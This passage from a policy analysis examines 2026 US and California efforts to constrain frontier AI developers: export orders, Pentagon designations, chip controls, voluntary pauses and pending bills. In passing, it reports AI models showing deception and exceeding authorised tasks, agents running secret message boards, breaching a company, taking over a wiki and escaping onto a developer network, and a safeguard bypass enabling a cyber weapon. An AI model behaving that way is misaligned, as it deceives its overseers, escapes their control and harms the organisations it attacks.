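The most forceful American action against a frontier model so far came from the Commerce Department. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched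 both models off for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Lutnick's letter meets all six parts of the test for an operational obligation. It specified who had to act, what they had to do and from when, and a department with enforcement powers backed it. But it bound only one company and set no standard that other developers could have followed to avoid the same treatment.

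The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

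The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted access for all foreign nationals. The export rules treat releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. But users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, so access might amount to releasing the technology.

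A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions a week later after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The courts may therefore never settle the question.

By then the administration was also influencing OpenAI, which initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved customers at officials' request (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default". In July, CNBC's sources said officials were now choosing which companies got early access to new models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

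None of this was formally compulsory. The June executive order behind the voluntary review disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But a developer that had just watched Anthropic lose two products had good reason to treat a request as an order. The public can't easily tell what the review requires, because its framework was still confidential in September, when campaigners used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it.

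### Chips and the Pentagon

Unlike AI safety laws, export controls on chips affect whether a developer can train a frontier model, because training one requires computing power. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

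If that estimate is right, a government can slow frontier training considerably without testing any models. The United States uses this power against foreign competitors but has no equivalent limit on the computing power American developers may use.

The Pentagon has used its buying power against a developer's safety limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to use their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. In August, a California court had found that a parallel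 designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The American government has the power to constrain frontier developers and used it in 2026, mainly to protect national security and its own freedom to use the models. Those aims overlapped with safety in the Fable case, at least by the government's account, but conflicted with it in the Pentagon case.

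### When developers stop themselves

OpenAI has held back training and releases that no AI safety law would have stopped. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

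In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

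The law may have played some part. OpenAI has signed the EU's code and has to follow a published framework in California, and releasing a model that failed the company's own tests could have caused trouble under either. Outsiders can't tell how much legal risk mattered compared with fear of another embarrassing incident.

OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause began and ended, and a competitor is free to choose differently. A Google DeepMind employee argued to Business Insider that only the leading companies are in a position to ease off, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause commitment.

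The White House accord is meant to get six companies to act together. Stan reports that they have promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and that they aim to have board committees review compliance in January. But the accord doesn't commit any of them to stop training or hold back a model.

### How far regulation should go

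People who want disclosure first argue that officials need evidence before they make rules, because if they set limits too early they could write the wrong ones into law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, makes the related point that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. He would rely on competing independent verifiers instead of detailed rules.

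The events of 2026 are stronger evidence that lawmakers cannot anticipate specific AI risks than that disclosure laws are an effective remedy. Nobody drafting SB 53 could have listed secret message boards among AI agents as a risk to regulate. But when such agents attacked a real company, the disclosure law produced no report, and the public learned about the attack from the companies involved.

That failure is the main argument for stronger reporting and audits. Arnold and Llerena want wider reporting and powers for regulators to investigate. They also object to some states' limits on officials passing on what they learn about internal use, because the federal government is usually better placed to act on a national security threat. A campaign coalition went further in its September letter to the Senate, published by ARI, asking for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards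 set by the government.

On 21 August, OpenAI joined the call for stronger duties. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to require better cybersecurity throughout development. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the takeover of the German wiki or an escape that stayed on the developer's own network.

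OpenAI's request for more regulation from California invited a charge of self-interest. The company had opposed the state's first bill and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could now advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could become a "moat" around established companies because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules a year earlier.

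The argument that regulation gives large companies a moat has limited force against SB 53 as it stands, since the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument would be stronger if legislators lowered the thresholds. A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked OpenAI's account of its past support but still welcomed the company's request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to many policymakers.

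Other people want the government to be able to stop developers from going ahead. OpenAI itself advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI safety summit, according to CSIS, and in August its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for national safety standards with a mechanism for pausing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the Commerce letter arrived that the government should have "the power to block or deter deployment" when outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. The best argument for such a power is that it applies to competitors as well. A company that would like to slow down but fears losing its lead risks less if its rivals have to slow down too, although developers in other countries may carry on.

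Supporters of a blocking power disagree about how easy it should be to use. After its models went offline, Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have let officials block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. That seems right, since Commerce needed only a letter in June, though this is also a reason for a developer to want a judge involved.

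The most serious objection to blocking powers is that they can disrupt useful work. Anthropic said its June shutdown recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people defending computer networks, and the government began relaxing the ban by restoring access for some of them. Lehane argues that defenders will need superior models to resist attackers using open ones, many of them Chinese and only months behind. Delaying every new model by six months would also delay those defences, so the value of such a rule would depend on whether it prevented more harm than it caused.

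### The bills in Congress and California

By early December, legislators had proposals for most of these positions. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two California bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would toughen SB 53, and SB 27 is meant to slow the development of more capable models. A third California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

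| Part | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | California AB 1 | California SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, from 10^25 operations | Frontier developers |
| Required act | Undergo evaluation | Get approval | Pass government tests and meet its standards | Admit embedded evaluators | Limit computing power for AI research and fund safety |
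| Trigger | Advanced model | Planned release | Planned internal use or release | Frontier development | AI research |
| Deadline or proof | Independent verification | Approval before release | Tests before use | Evaluators' access | Monthly report |
| Authority | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator | Commerce regulator | State officials | State officials |
| Consequence | Officials can block the model | No release | Blocked release, halting orders and liability | Penalties and emergency shutdown | Penalties |

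All five have an answer for each part, unlike the strategies and pledges, but they would affect different decisions.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would mainly change the release row. Both would replace the improvised export letter with a power Congress wrote for the purpose. MONITOR would keep a model off the market until officials approved it. Under FRONTIER, officials would have to intervene, and the revised version has no binding federal safety standards to guide them. An official deciding whether to block a model might therefore face the same argument over what counts as too dangerous that Commerce and Anthropic had in June.

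The SAFE AI Act could change all four rows. Government evaluators working inside each company would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the commerce secretary could order emergency halts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also impose limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to frontier development. Computing power is one such input, so the Act is the only one of the three federal bills that clearly covers the decision to start a large training run. The centre could also require human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated research.

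These powers depend on having staff to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a requirement for approval binds only "in proportion to" the centre's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors. That favours SAFE over the other two bills, which rely on outside verifiers, but only if Congress pays for the staff. The institute also considers liability for severe harm essential if the other duties are to have consequences. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a company like Hugging Face might not have to wait for a regulator to act.

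AB 1 would mainly increase what California knows about how developers train models and use them internally. Embedded evaluators could notice an incident that a developer had missed or chosen not to report. The bill also treats AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Its shutdown provisions would change the withdrawal row only if officials could order a shutdown themselves. Requiring developers to be able to shut down a model, as SB 1047 did, would leave the decision with the company.

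SB 27 would go beyond requiring information about internal use. It would temporarily ban developers from using a new model for AI research and cap the share of computing power that goes to such research. It could also allow direct limits on how fast capabilities advance.

A cap on the share of chips used for research would work unevenly, because the number allowed would rise with a developer's total. Under a 30% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 300,000 for research. If it doubled its data centres to serve more customers, it could use 600,000, so research could still expand quickly. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as research when the same chips serve customers by day and run experiments at night. Mowshowitz reports that one OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 has doubts about SB 27 because he worries about using fractional caps as the measure. The speed limits would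 avoid the problem of growing data centres, but officials would need a trustworthy way to measure capability.

None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SAFE is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would not apply until September 2028.

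California could move sooner. Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both bills, the Assembly speaker is a co-author of AB 1, and Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills.
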